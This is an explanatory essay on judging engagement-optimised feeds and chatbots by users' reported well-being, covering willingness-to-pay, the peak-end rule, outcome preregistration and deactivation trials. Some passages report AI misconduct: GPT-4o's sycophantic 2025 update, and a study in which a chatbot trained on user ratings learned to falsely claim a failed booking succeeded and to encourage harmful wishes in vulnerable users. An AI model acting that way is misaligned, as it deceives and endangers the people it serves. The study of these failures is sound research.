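# Judging engagement-driven products and AI systems by their users' reported well-being

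## What engagement, choice and reported well-being say about a user's interests

Companies that run social media feeds, video apps and chatbots usually tune them to increase use, which may or may not leave users better off. Researchers have two main ways to judge whether it does. Economists have traditionally looked at what people choose and how much they would have to be paid to stop using a product. Psychologists, and a growing number of economists, ask people how they feel and how satisfied they are with their lives. The choice of method matters when the two disagree, as they do for some social media products. People ask for a lot of money to give these products up, then report feeling slightly better without them.

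### How companies build products around use

Engagement is the observed use of a product, such as time spent, clicks, replies and return visits. It is easy to record and available within seconds, so it is a convenient target for software that learns from data. Engagement-driven influence is the effect a system has on its users when its makers have selected or trained it to increase use or immediate approval.

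The feed, the older case, runs on a recommender system, which *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines as an algorithm that selects, filters and personalises content. Meta describes how its own feed works in *Facebook Feed AI system*, a page it updated in June 2026. The system gathers posts from the user's friends, groups and followed pages, and a lightweight model narrows them to about 500. Other models then predict whether the user will scroll past each post, open the list of people who liked it, or follow a link to another site and stay there a while. The system turns these predictions into a score for each post and sorts the posts by score.

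X, formerly Twitter, ranks posts in a similar way. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, X's software predicts how likely the user is to like a post, reply to it, linger over it or block its author, gives each reaction a weight, and adds up the results. Both companies use more than clicks and time spent, and Meta also asks some users whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict what else they will find worthwhile.

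In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, a set of reward signals rates the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users click in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early view was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

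Before OpenAI launched an update to GPT‑4o, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI sided with the users. Four employees recalled in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that one candidate version stood out in those trials because people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days and conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

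Even without flattery, a click is weak evidence of value. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models this mathematically. On each visit, a user sees two items and either picks the one she values more or leaves. Suppose both are popular items whose value varies around an average of *V*, on a scale where leaving is worth zero on average. The chance that she picks something is then 2*e^V* / (1 + 2*e^V*), and the average value she gets from the visit is ln(1 + 2*e^V*). Raising *V* from 1 to 2 increases the chance of a pick from about 84 to 94 per cent, a rise of 11 per cent, but increases the average value she gets by 48 per cent. Engagement rises less because a visit can end in at most one pick, while the value she gets has no upper limit.

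The gap between engagement and benefit widens when some items delight a few people and bore everyone else. If those people are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement will never show the items, since most users would skip them. Besbes and colleagues compared this policy with one that mixes in niche items at the start and learns from how users respond. For a platform that cares almost as much about future visits as present ones, the mixed policy lowered engagement by 0.12 per cent and raised users' value by 53.4 per cent. These figures come from a stylised model, not from data on a real platform. The users in the model have no bad habits and always pick the best option in front of them, so the gap does not depend on addiction.

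Some evidence from real feeds also suggests a gap between what users engage with and what they say they prefer. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a newest-first feed and found that users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking selected for them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults curate their own news feeds. These resembled the engagement-maximising feed even less than randomly generated feeds did. However, people may report the tastes they would like to have. Economists usually start with what people will pay, which is harder to fake.

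### Choice and price as evidence of benefit

Under the choice-based standard of welfare, a person is better off with whatever they choose or would pay more for, so an economist does not have to decide what is good for them. The rationale is that people know their own tastes and circumstances better than an observer does, and that choosing one thing means giving up another. Someone who pays $5 for a sandwich could have kept the money, so they presumably value the sandwich at $5 or more.

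Most feeds and many chatbots are free, so researchers have no purchases to observe. Instead, they ask how much money it would take to make a user stop. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which a user would give up a product for a stated time. For example, if a user would accept $100 but not $99 to give up a photo-sharing app for a month, her WTA for that month is $100.

Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay. Marta pays nothing, so her surplus is the whole $100. If the app charged her $15 a month and she still valued it at $100, her surplus would be $85. Suppose two of her friends also use the free app and would ask for $20 and $240. Together the three have a surplus of $360 a month, an average of $120 each, although Marta, in the middle, asked for only $100. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues,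 2019) describes the standard calculation for a whole platform, which multiplies the average price by the number of users. A minority with very high prices can therefore account for much of the total.

Allcott and colleagues point out that this method assumes people allocate their time and money correctly. For an app like Marta's, that requires a few conditions, each of which can fail.

Marta's $100 reflects the app's value to her only if she knows how it affects her, and she may not. Allcott and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Sagioglu and Greitemeyer, in which participants expected twenty minutes on Facebook to make them feel better but felt worse afterward. If Marta makes the same mistake, part of her $100 is for a benefit she doesn't get.

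She also needs enough self-control for her use to match her own plans. If she means to look at the app for five minutes before bed and is still scrolling at one in the morning, her hours on it are poor evidence of what she wants, and her price may include the discomfort of breaking a habit. (Economists have formal models of impulsive use of this sort.)

The remaining condition is that everyone else stays on the app. Suppose Marta's dance class announces its rehearsals there. She names her price assuming the rest of the class will stay, so part of the $100 compensates her for being left out. If the whole class moved to a group text together, she might ask for $10. Adding up individual prices could then overstate what users would lose if the app disappeared. Allcott and colleagues give a related warning about their own results: because of these network effects, taking a platform away from a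 large share of its users would probably have different effects from taking it away from a few.

Prices can still be good evidence when one of the conditions fails slightly, and a person's insistence on $100 is usually informative. But a researcher can't tell from the price alone whether the conditions hold, and needs other evidence to find out.

### Reported well-being

One possible guide to users' interests is what they report about their own lives. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recommends common methods to national statistics offices. Its *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) defines subjective well-being as good mental states, including people's evaluations of their lives and their emotional reactions to what happens to them. By 2023, close to 90 per cent of OECD countries asked about life satisfaction in nationally representative household surveys.

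The OECD divides reported well-being into three components. Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their life. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) measures it with the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", which respondents answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Momentary feeling, or affect, is a person's emotional state at a particular time. The OECD asks how much of yesterday the person felt happy, worried, calm or sad, because reports over longer periods depend more on memory. Sense of purpose, or eudaimonia, is the feeling of living well, and the main question asks how worthwhile people find the things they do.

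These can change in different ways. Suppose Marta also runs the dance class's page on the app. In a month without the app, she might feel calmer from day to day, rate her life about the same, and miss having the page to look after.

Reports like Marta's can capture how an outcome feels while a person lives through it. Economists call this experienced utility, and a price reflects it only indirectly. The reports also depend on Marta noticing how she feels, answering honestly, and using the numbers the same way in both months.

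Studies measure well-being on many different scales. To make their results comparable, researchers divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation (SD), which is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people stay off an app for a month while another 1,000 keep using it as before. At the end, the first group averages 7.2 on life satisfaction and the second averages 7.0. If the standard deviation is 2, the effect is (7.2 − 7.0) / 2, or 0.1 SD. On a mood scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, a gap of 2 points would also be an effect of 0.1 SD.

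If the answers follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD, here 0.2 points, would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. That is a small shift, but the average would also rise by 0.2 points if one person in ten gained two points and nobody else changed. The effect size also depends on who is measured, since the same 0.2 points would be 0.2 SD among users whose answers vary less, with a standard deviation of 1.

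### Manipulation and paternalism

Manipulation is influence that gets around a person's judgement, for instance by hiding a relevant fact or playing on a weakness, whereas honest persuasion offers reasons or information. The word is loaded in ordinary speech but need not be here. People disagree about the exact boundary and about whether manipulation has to be intentional.

Engagement-driven influence need not be manipulative. A feed that puts a sister's wedding photos at the top will increase use, and the user will be glad to see them. But training towards approval can reward manipulation that nobody planned. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by another language model. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket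 and the booking tool failed. The simulated user could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim that it had booked the ticket.

In another scenario, the simulated users brought personal problems to the chatbot as if to a therapist. When only 2 per cent of them rewarded bad advice, the chatbot learned to identify those users and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with everyone else. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of users who rate bad advice highly would be enough to cause the problem. They do not claim that their simulated ratings represent real users in general.

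Paternalism is overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. A government acts paternalistically if it bans an app because its users would be happier without it. A company does so more mildly if, for the same reason, it sets a daily time limit by default that users can turn off. Banning an app to protect other people, such as targets of harassment, is not paternalistic in this sense, and neither is telling users what a study found and letting them decide. Many people accept some paternalism, so calling a measure paternalistic is not enough to show that it is wrong.

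### A price and a rating that disagree

Suppose a researcher pays Marta her $100 and she stays off the app for the month. She rated her life at 6 out of 10 beforehand, and during the month she rates it at 7 and says she feels calmer most days. The payment only just made up for losing the app if we judge by her price, but by her ratings she was better off without it.

One person's month is weak evidence, since the money or a good week at work could have lifted her mood. But Allcott and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2018 experiment with American Facebook users. The median price users required to leave Facebook for four weeks was $100, and leaving improved their reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations.

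Marta may have misjudged what the app did for her. Or she may have judged correctly and cared about things that a life-satisfaction score hardly reflects, such as keeping up with her dance class. Her price may mostly reflect that her friends stayed, or her ratings may have drifted for reasons unrelated to the app. Each explanation leads to a different view of her interests, and the price and the rating alone do not show which one is right.

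In interpreting their own results, Allcott and colleagues left open whether the well-being test is a more reliable guide to a user's interests than her choices and the prices she names. They cited research suggesting that people aim at more than subjective well-being when they make decisions, and other research showing that the prices people name are easy to manipulate. A rating could be a better guide than a price in some settings and a worse one in others, depending on which of the conditions above fails.

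The other question is whether the well-being test is less paternalistic. Marta gave the ratings herself, so a researcher who relies on them is not imposing an outsider's idea of a good life. But she also named the price, and anyone who acts on the ratings alone, for example by removing the app or switching off the feature that keeps her there, sets aside a judgement that was equally hers.

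## Choosing which kind of well-being to measure

Researchers must decide what Marta should rate before they can compare her rating with her price. Mood and life satisfaction can change differently, so one tester might report a gain from her month offline while another, using a different measure, reports none. The choice depends partly on practical matters such as cost and partly on a view about what makes a person's life go well. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked on the problem for about twenty years and came to doubt the measure he had started with.

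### Experienced utility

In 1789, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Economists gradually came to use the word for the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call the modern notion decision utility and the older one experienced utility. Economists had dropped experienced utility because they thought nobody could measure another person's feelings, and nobody needed to, since rational people would choose whatever felt best.

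Kahneman and colleagues disputed both points. They argued that pleasure and pain are no more private than the feeling of hot and cold, which psychologists measure routinely. Reports of pain rise with the strength of an electric shock in an orderly way that is similar from person to person. As for choice, they imagined a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

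Most outcomes last longer than a shock, so the theory needs several notions of experienced utility. Instant utility is how good or bad a single moment feels, which a person can report on the spot. Remembered utility is the person's verdict afterwards on a whole episode, such as a holiday or a medical procedure. Total utility is what an observer calculates by combining all the moments of the episode under stated rules. Nobody feels total utility directly. It serves as a standard, and a person's memory of an episode can be wrong by that standard. (There is also predicted utility, a belief about how something will feel, which is what Marta relies on when she names her price.)

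### When the total is the sum of the moments

Suppose Marta rates her mood continuously, with zero for neutral, positive numbers for pleasant moments and negative numbers for unpleasant ones. Her ratings trace a curve over time, and the area between the curve and the zero line is an obvious candidate for the total. Kahneman and colleagues worked out what one has to accept for this to be right:

- Adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total unchanged.
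- Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after.

Given a technical assumption about continuity, these conditions hold exactly when episodes rank by *U* = ∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*. Here *u*(*t*) is instant utility at time *t*, and *v* is a non-decreasing function that converts ratings into amounts of value, with zero for a neutral moment. The conversion is needed because a mood rated 4 may not be twice as good as one rated 2. If a one-point rise adds the same value anywhere on the scale, *v* is unnecessary and the total is the plain sum of the ratings over time.

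Under this formula, the full duration of an experience counts but the order of its moments doesn't, so ten good minutes at the start of an evening count as much as ten at the end.

The condition about replacing parts is the most demanding. A brisk afternoon walk is worth more after a morning at a desk than after a morning of tennis, so its value seems to depend on what came before. Kahneman and colleagues answered that the theory adds up feelings, not activities, so any effect of the morning should already show in how the walk feels.

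Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds it philosophically doubtful that the parts of an experience contribute independently to its total value and that their timing doesn't matter. Someone might reasonably prefer a life that gets better to one that gets worse, even if the moments add up to the same amount. He also doubts that the neutral point stays constant, since a person who becomes rich enough for caviar may no longer enjoy tuna as she did. Kahneman and colleagues held that different things may feel neutral at different times but that the neutral feeling itself is constant. This is plausible over an hour in a laboratory but less certain over months.

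The 1997 paper applies its method only where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion", which it holds is true of some human outcomes but not all. Adding up Marta's moods therefore cannot settle whether she is better off until someone has argued that how the month felt is what matters. That is easy to argue for a feed she opens to relax, and harder for an app she uses to run her dance class's page. Kahneman made a similar point in a 2007 lecture at the Office of Health Economics (OHE), a British research organisation. According to OHE's *Kahneman's legacy in health economics*, he said that both decision and experienced utility mattered and that how to measure states of health was ultimately a policy question.

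### The cold-water experiment

A tester could ask people afterwards how they had felt if people remembered each moment accurately. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested this with 32 male students at the University of California. In the short trial, each student held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 seconds more while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most found less painful but still unpleasant. Half the students had the short trial first. In both trials, students continuously reported their discomfort by turning a dial from 0 to 14.

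The experimenter then told each student he would repeat one of the trials and asked him to choose. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and some extra, so a student trying to minimise pain would have chosen the short one, but 22 of the 32 chose the long trial. Discomfort after 60 seconds was nearly the same in both trials, at 8.4 and 8.3, and in the long trial it then fell by an average of 2.65 points. Of the 21 students who reported a clear fall, 17 chose the long trial, compared with five of the 11 who reported little or none. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 students chose the long trial.

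The students might have chosen the long trial for a good reason, such as wanting a gentler finish, but when they compared the trials afterwards, they wrongly rated it, on average, as causing less discomfort overall. Most of them knew it had lasted longer but ignored this. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that the students had made a mistake, choosing the trial whose memory they disliked less. The pattern fits the peak-end rule, which says that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one, and mostly neglect its length.

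A doctor could give patients a better memory of a painful procedure by adding a minute of milder pain at the end. Kahneman and colleagues expected that few patients would agree to this in advance, but that most who had been through both versions would ask for the longer one. They did not claim to know which preference should count.

These were small groups of young men in a test lasting a minute and a half, but the effect also appears elsewhere. In a hospital study that the 1997 paper describes, patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The average of the worst and last ratings correlated 0.67 with their later verdicts, while the length of the procedure correlated only 0.03. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 for the peak-end measure and essentially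 none for duration. The plain average of all the moments, however, predicted people's verdicts about as well as the peak and the end did. People's later verdicts may therefore be a fair guide to how an episode felt on average but a poor guide to how long it lasted.

Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, had 1,889 people in Germany and Poland rate their well-being at four or five random times a day for four weeks, and then asked them to look back. Peaks and endings disproportionately influenced the later judgements, though how much depended on the wording of the question. The best, worst or last weeks had more influence than single moments. A tester who asks about well-being only at the end of a month-long trial should therefore expect the final week to have a disproportionate influence on the answers.

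Mitrouchev thinks the evidence that experienced utility differs from decision utility is still too limited, and that economists may have to return to choice as the standard. The cold-water result is hard to explain away, but it concerns an unfamiliar experience that people had been through only twice, so it does not establish that Marta misjudges an app she has used every day for years.

### Two chat sessions scored two ways

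Suppose Marta uses a chatbot on two evenings and rates her mood every five minutes, from −5 to 5. On Monday she plans a dance routine for half an hour and enjoys it steadily. On Tuesday the conversation is dull until the last few minutes, when the chatbot lavishly praises her choreography.

| | 5 min | 10 min | 15 min | 20 min | 25 min | 30 min | Sum of moments | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
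| Monday | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | – | – | 8 | 5 |

Monday's session scores much higher on the sum of moments, but Tuesday's scores much higher on the peak and the end. If Marta's memory follows the peak-end rule, she will say on Wednesday that Tuesday's session was better and want another like it. A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation has the same weakness, because she gives it while the last few replies are fresh in her mind. Training a chatbot on such ratings could favour sessions like Tuesday's.

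Monday's higher sum of moments is fairly robust to doubts about whether the steps on the mood scale are equal. If moods of 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 2 and 3 units, Tuesday's sum exceeds Monday's only if a mood of 5 is worth more than 14 units.

The sum, however, counts the ten minutes after Tuesday's session as neutral, since nothing in the table covers them. If Marta spent them on the phone to a friend and rated both intervals 5, her Tuesday half-hour would come to 18 and exceed Monday's. Adding up mood within sessions makes any mildly pleasant product look better the longer people use it, so the measure rewards engagement again. Rating the whole day, including the hours when the product is off, fixes this.

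### Can a slice of life be scored on its own?

Even a full day may be too short a period to judge on its own. *Back to Kahneman* (Read, 2024) proposes two conditions that the "separate value judgment" would have to establish before a tester could rely on experienced utility. Comprehensiveness requires the measure to capture everything relevant about how each moment feels. Personal independence requires an episode to contribute the same amount to a life whatever else that life contains.

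A chat session may fail both conditions. If a researcher asks Marta for her mood during the session, she may report how she feels about the conversation and leave out her worry over an unpaid bill. She may also lose an hour's sleep because of the session, or gain the nerve to ring an old friend the next day. Read could not think of any episode that was fully independent of the rest of a person's life. He provisionally concluded that the theory may fit very few outcomes, or none, unless someone measures an entire life. He also suggested that Vincent van Gogh might have preferred his own life of struggle to a happier, unremarkable one.

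Kahneman died in March 2024, some months before the paper appeared, but his 1997 paper contains part of an answer. It requires each rating to include the after-effects of earlier events, so Marta's lost sleep should show up in the next morning's ratings, if someone collects them.

A tester running a randomised trial also needs less than Read asks for. Because she is comparing two groups, she does not need a complete score for anybody's life. She needs only to be confident that whatever she leaves unmeasured is not large enough to reverse the difference between the groups. That assumption is reasonable for an unpaid bill, which is equally likely in either group, but riskier for a friendship that lapses during a month offline and never recovers. This does not answer the van Gogh case, which is an objection to using feelings as the standard at all.

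### Comparing the instruments

Experience sampling comes closest to measuring instant utility. A phone prompts people at random times and asks how they feel at that moment. This demands a lot of participants. In the largest of Scharbert and colleagues' four samples, they answered an average of 66 out of roughly 112 prompts, and the researchers offered personal feedback and entry to a €10,000 raffle to keep them responding. If people skip prompts mostly when they are miserable or absorbed in something, the average will be biased. In a study that takes away a phone app, each prompt also sends people back to their phones.

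In day reconstruction, which Kahneman championed as a cheaper substitute, people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each one. Frijters (2024), in *Happiness fast and slow?*, cites a 2010 study in which unemployed people came out as happy as people with jobs. They were less happy during each activity, but they spent no time at work, which most people do not enjoy. Unemployed people report far lower life satisfaction than people with jobs, which fits better with how hard they try to find work.

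Frijters connects findings like these with Kahneman's change of mind. In a 2018 interview with the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, Kahneman said that people wanted to be satisfied with their lives when they looked back, rather than happy in the sense he had defined. The unemployment result suggests that either measure alone could mislead testers. An app that fills the hours someone would otherwise spend on chores or job applications could improve her days, as measured by day reconstruction, while her life satisfaction falls.

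Life satisfaction lets people judge their lives by their own standards, and measuring it takes one question. But the answer reflects the story people tell about their lives, and Frijters points out that others can change that story. If the story is all that matters, then misleading people into a happier version of it counts as a benefit, which is a problem when testing a chatbot that flatters its users.

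Two narrower instruments are also common. In the World Health Organization's WHO-5, people rate how often five statements were true of them over the past two weeks, such as that they felt calm and relaxed or woke up rested. Researchers convert the ratings to a score from 0 to 100. The UCLA loneliness scale has 20 questions about companionship and isolation, and a short version has three.

A composite index converts several scales to standard deviations and averages them. Allcott and colleagues used one to report the well-being gain in their 2018 Facebook experiment. Averaging reduces the effect of noise in any single answer, but it can hide disagreement between the scales. If a product raises mood by 0.2 SD, lowers life satisfaction by 0.1 SD and leaves loneliness unchanged, the index rises by about 0.03 SD and the product seems to do almost nothing. An article on the blog Replication Index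 raises a more basic objection, that a combined score has no clear meaning because life satisfaction and mood belong to different philosophical traditions, one that lets people judge their lives by their own criteria and one that treats well-being as pleasant feeling.

| Instrument | Measures well | Leaves out | Speed of response | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience sampling | Feelings as they occur, across the whole day | Any judgement of life as a whole; moments when people ignore the prompt | Hours | High: several prompts a day and some reward for answering |
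| Day reconstruction | Feelings, matched to activities | Any judgement of life as a whole; details people forget overnight | About a day | Fairly high: one long questionnaire for each day |
| Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | A person's own verdict on her life | Daily ups and downs, and the reasons for the verdict | Usually weeks or months | Very low: one question |
| WHO-5 | Good spirits, energy and rest | Relationships and purpose | About two weeks | Low: five questions |
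| UCLA loneliness scale | A felt lack of company | Nearly everything else | Usually weeks | Low: 3 or 20 questions |
| Composite index | Changes that affect most of its parts | Disagreements among its parts | Depends on its parts | The cost of all its parts |

Different instruments often give different results. Scharbert and colleagues report that correlations between people's average momentary ratings and their later judgements typically range from 0.40 to 0.80. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, responses to the daily text messages also did not closely match responses to the surveys.

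### Naming the primary outcome in advance

A study can include several of these instruments, but the tester should name one as the primary outcome, the measure on which she will base the main conclusion. She should also preregister that choice by filing a dated public plan before she sees any results.

A workable rule is to write down the claim first and then pick the measure that would test it. Someone who suspects that a feed spoils people's evenings should measure evening mood, by experience sampling or day reconstruction. If the claim is that users would judge their lives to be better without the feed, life satisfaction is the right measure. People often worry that companion chatbots crowd out friends, and loneliness is the best measure for that concern.

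The tester should then check that the measure can move within the time available. Life satisfaction will probably barely change in a two-week trial, so a null result would mean very little. She can lengthen the trial or narrow her claim. Switching to a measure that changes faster while keeping the original claim would not work, because she would be answering a different question.

The plan should give the exact wording of the question, the days on which people will answer it, how the answers will be combined into a score, and the smallest difference that would matter. It should also explain, in a sentence or two, the value judgement behind treating this measure as evidence about these users' interests. The study's other measures are then secondary, and the tester should report all of them, including those that did not change.

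Choosing the outcome after seeing the results makes it easy to find an effect that isn't there. Suppose a product has no effect on its users' well-being, and a tester compares two groups on six measures, each with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the measures were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. If she took each measure halfway through as well as at the end, she would have twelve comparisons, and the chance would rise to 46 per cent. Real measures of well-being overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

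Choosing a measure after seeing the results can mislead readers even when every effect is real. In one trial of AI chatbots, loneliness changed but mood did not, so a company and its critics could each have written an accurate headline from the same data. Readers can compare the paper with the registered plan. If the headline uses a measure other than the one the researchers registered, the result is a reason to run another trial with the headline measure as the primary outcome.

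## Designing the experiment: removing the product or changing how it behaves

After recording the primary outcome, the tester has to decide what to change in people's lives, and she should randomly assign who gets the change. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, young people chose whether to join the detox group, so their motivation or the severity of their symptoms may explain part of any difference between the groups.

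In a randomised experiment, a researcher can take the product away from some of the people who use it, give it to some who don't, or leave it in place and change how it behaves for some users.

### What each design measures

An experiment that takes a product away from existing users is usually called a deactivation experiment. It measures the net effect on them of stopping for a while. The whole product is removed at once, so Marta would lose her dance class's notices and the habit of checking her phone in queues along with the ranked feed, and she would fill the time with something else.

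Giving the product to new users measures the effect of taking it up. This is hard to do with a popular app, because the few adults who don't have it usually have a reason not to. Researchers sometimes use a gradual launch instead. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who used the fact that Facebook reached different colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005. They estimated that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. But Facebook then had no news feed and less than a hundredth of its present users. Taking up a product also differs from giving it up, because a new user hasn't yet built habits around it.

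In the remaining design, both groups keep using the product, but one gets a different version. Only this design separates the effect of engagement-driven influence from the effects of the rest of the product. Suppose notices and messages from friends raise well-being by 0.10 SD among people like Marta, while the app's ranking of posts lowers it by 0.04 SD. A tester who took the app away would see well-being fall by 0.06 SD and might conclude that the ranking was harmless. If the tester switched off only the ranking, well-being would rise by 0.04 SD.

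Companies can easily test changes to how a product behaves because they control the software. Outsiders usually need the company's help, or a setting that users can change themselves, which may be why most independent evidence comes from taking products away.

### Six weeks off Facebook or Instagram

Allcott and colleagues ran the largest deactivation experiments so far, one on Facebook and one on Instagram, in the weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. They worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, and several of the researchers were Meta employees. The independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. The journal version (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), in the November issue of *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, has the same main results as the working paper.

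Meta placed invitations at the top of users' feeds and asked those who clicked what weekly payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts. People willing to do it for $25 a week could join. The main analysis covered those who had been using the platform for at least 15 minutes a day, 19,857 people on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram. The researchers randomly chose 27 per cent of them and offered each $150 to stay off for six weeks. They offered the other 73 per cent, the control group, $25 to stay off for only the first week, and made this group larger because its members cost less. Everyone could still use Messenger and WhatsApp.

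The control group also took a short break. If its members had carried on as usual, they would have known that they had missed out on the break and the money, and they might have answered differently or ignored the final survey. With a short break, both groups went through deactivation and saw themselves as taking part in a study of it. Allcott and colleagues chose this design to reduce unequal dropout, side effects of the deactivation process itself, and people's tendency to give the answers they think researchers want.

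The drawback is that the experiments measured the effect of five additional weeks off rather than six weeks against none. Any lasting effect of the first week would appear in both groups and cancel out. This is less of a worry because the final survey, which began on 4 November, asked about the past four weeks, and by then the control group had been back online for five. The difference in payment is harder to dismiss, since an extra $125 might have cheered some people up.

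The survey asked how much of the time people had felt happy, depressed and anxious, from "never" to "all of the time", and the researchers combined the answers into an index. Compared with the control group, people who stayed off Facebook improved by 0.060 SD and people who stayed off Instagram by 0.041 SD. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the improvement is equivalent to 3.8 per cent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The gains are about 22 per cent (Facebook) and 15 per cent (Instagram) of the average gain from psychological interventions such as mindfulness training in a 2021 meta-analysis. Still, the control group's mood was 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the election than before or after it, so the breaks offset more than half of that decline.

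The Instagram result is also less certain. Before correction, its p-value is 0.016, meaning that if Instagram had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in 1.6 per cent of experiments. But in their registered plan, the researchers listed the mood index among 61 primary and secondary outcomes, most of them political, and said they would correct for that number. The corrected p-value is 0.139, above the 0.05 threshold they had set. The Facebook result is well below the threshold, at 0.002.

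The gains seemed to vary with age and sex. The gain from leaving Facebook was larger among people aged 35 and over than among younger users. The gain from leaving Instagram was 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24 and less than half that in every other group. The Instagram difference fits public concern about young women, but both differences are tentative. The researchers had not preregistered these comparisons for mood and did not correct for splitting the sample in several ways, and the evidence that the four Instagram groups differed was borderline (p = 0.062).

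### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health*, blocked all mobile internet rather than a single app. They recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada who agreed to install software that cut off internet access on their phones for two weeks. Calls and texts still worked, and participants could use the internet on other devices. One group started the block immediately. The other used their phones as usual for two weeks before starting, so they served as a control at first and later let the researchers check whether the effect appeared again.

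The first group's score on a seven-point well-being index, which combined life satisfaction with mood, rose from 4.65 to 5.05, while the waiting group's score barely moved, from 4.45 to 4.54. The waiting group's score rose to 4.93 after its own block began. Castelo and colleagues report the first group's gain as 0.46 SD, which looks about eight times the Facebook effect.

But the two figures are on different scales, because Allcott and colleagues divided by the spread of people's answers, while Castelo and colleagues divided by the spread of the changes in those answers, which is smaller when each person's answers are fairly stable. In the Castelo study, the first group gained 0.31 points more than the waiting group, and the published standard errors imply a spread of about 1.2 points in people's scores. Dividing by that spread, as is usual, gives an effect of roughly 0.26 SD, which is still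 large. Text messages also asked participants about their current mood four times a week, and in the first two weeks the first group's mood was 0.33 SD better than the waiting group's.

Castelo and colleagues report that 91 per cent of participants improved on at least one of well-being, mental health and attention, but this figure is also less impressive than it sounds. In the waiting group, before anyone had blocked anything, 47, 52 and 46 per cent improved on these three measures. If the measures were independent, about 86 per cent of that group would have improved on at least one of them.

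Several things could explain why this trial had a larger effect than the election experiments. The block cut average phone use in the first group from 314 to 161 minutes a day, and people reported more time socialising in person, exercising and being in nature. The participants were also unusually keen to use their phones less, with 83 per cent rating their motivation at 5 or more out of 7. The block removed maps, email and news along with the feeds, so the result cannot show how much harm came from products designed to hold people's attention.

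### Changing the feed while people keep using it

Twitter's internal randomised tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with its engagement-based ranking than with a newest-first feed, so by the company's measure they preferred the ranking. Milli and colleagues checked this against users' own views in February 2023, with 806 Americans who installed a browser extension. The extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Each participant then saw their tweets, about twenty in all, in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

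Tweets chosen by the ranking made readers angrier, by 0.27 SD, and slightly sadder, more anxious and happier, by 0.09 to 0.12 SD. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.37 SD. Because platforms test their rankings for whether people come back, Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make readers happier, which it did, and less angry, sad and anxious, which it did not.

When users rated the tweets by what they wanted, they scored the ranked ones only 0.06 SD higher overall, even though ranking clearly increases use. They scored the political ones 0.18 SD lower, and politics was the subject that made people angriest.

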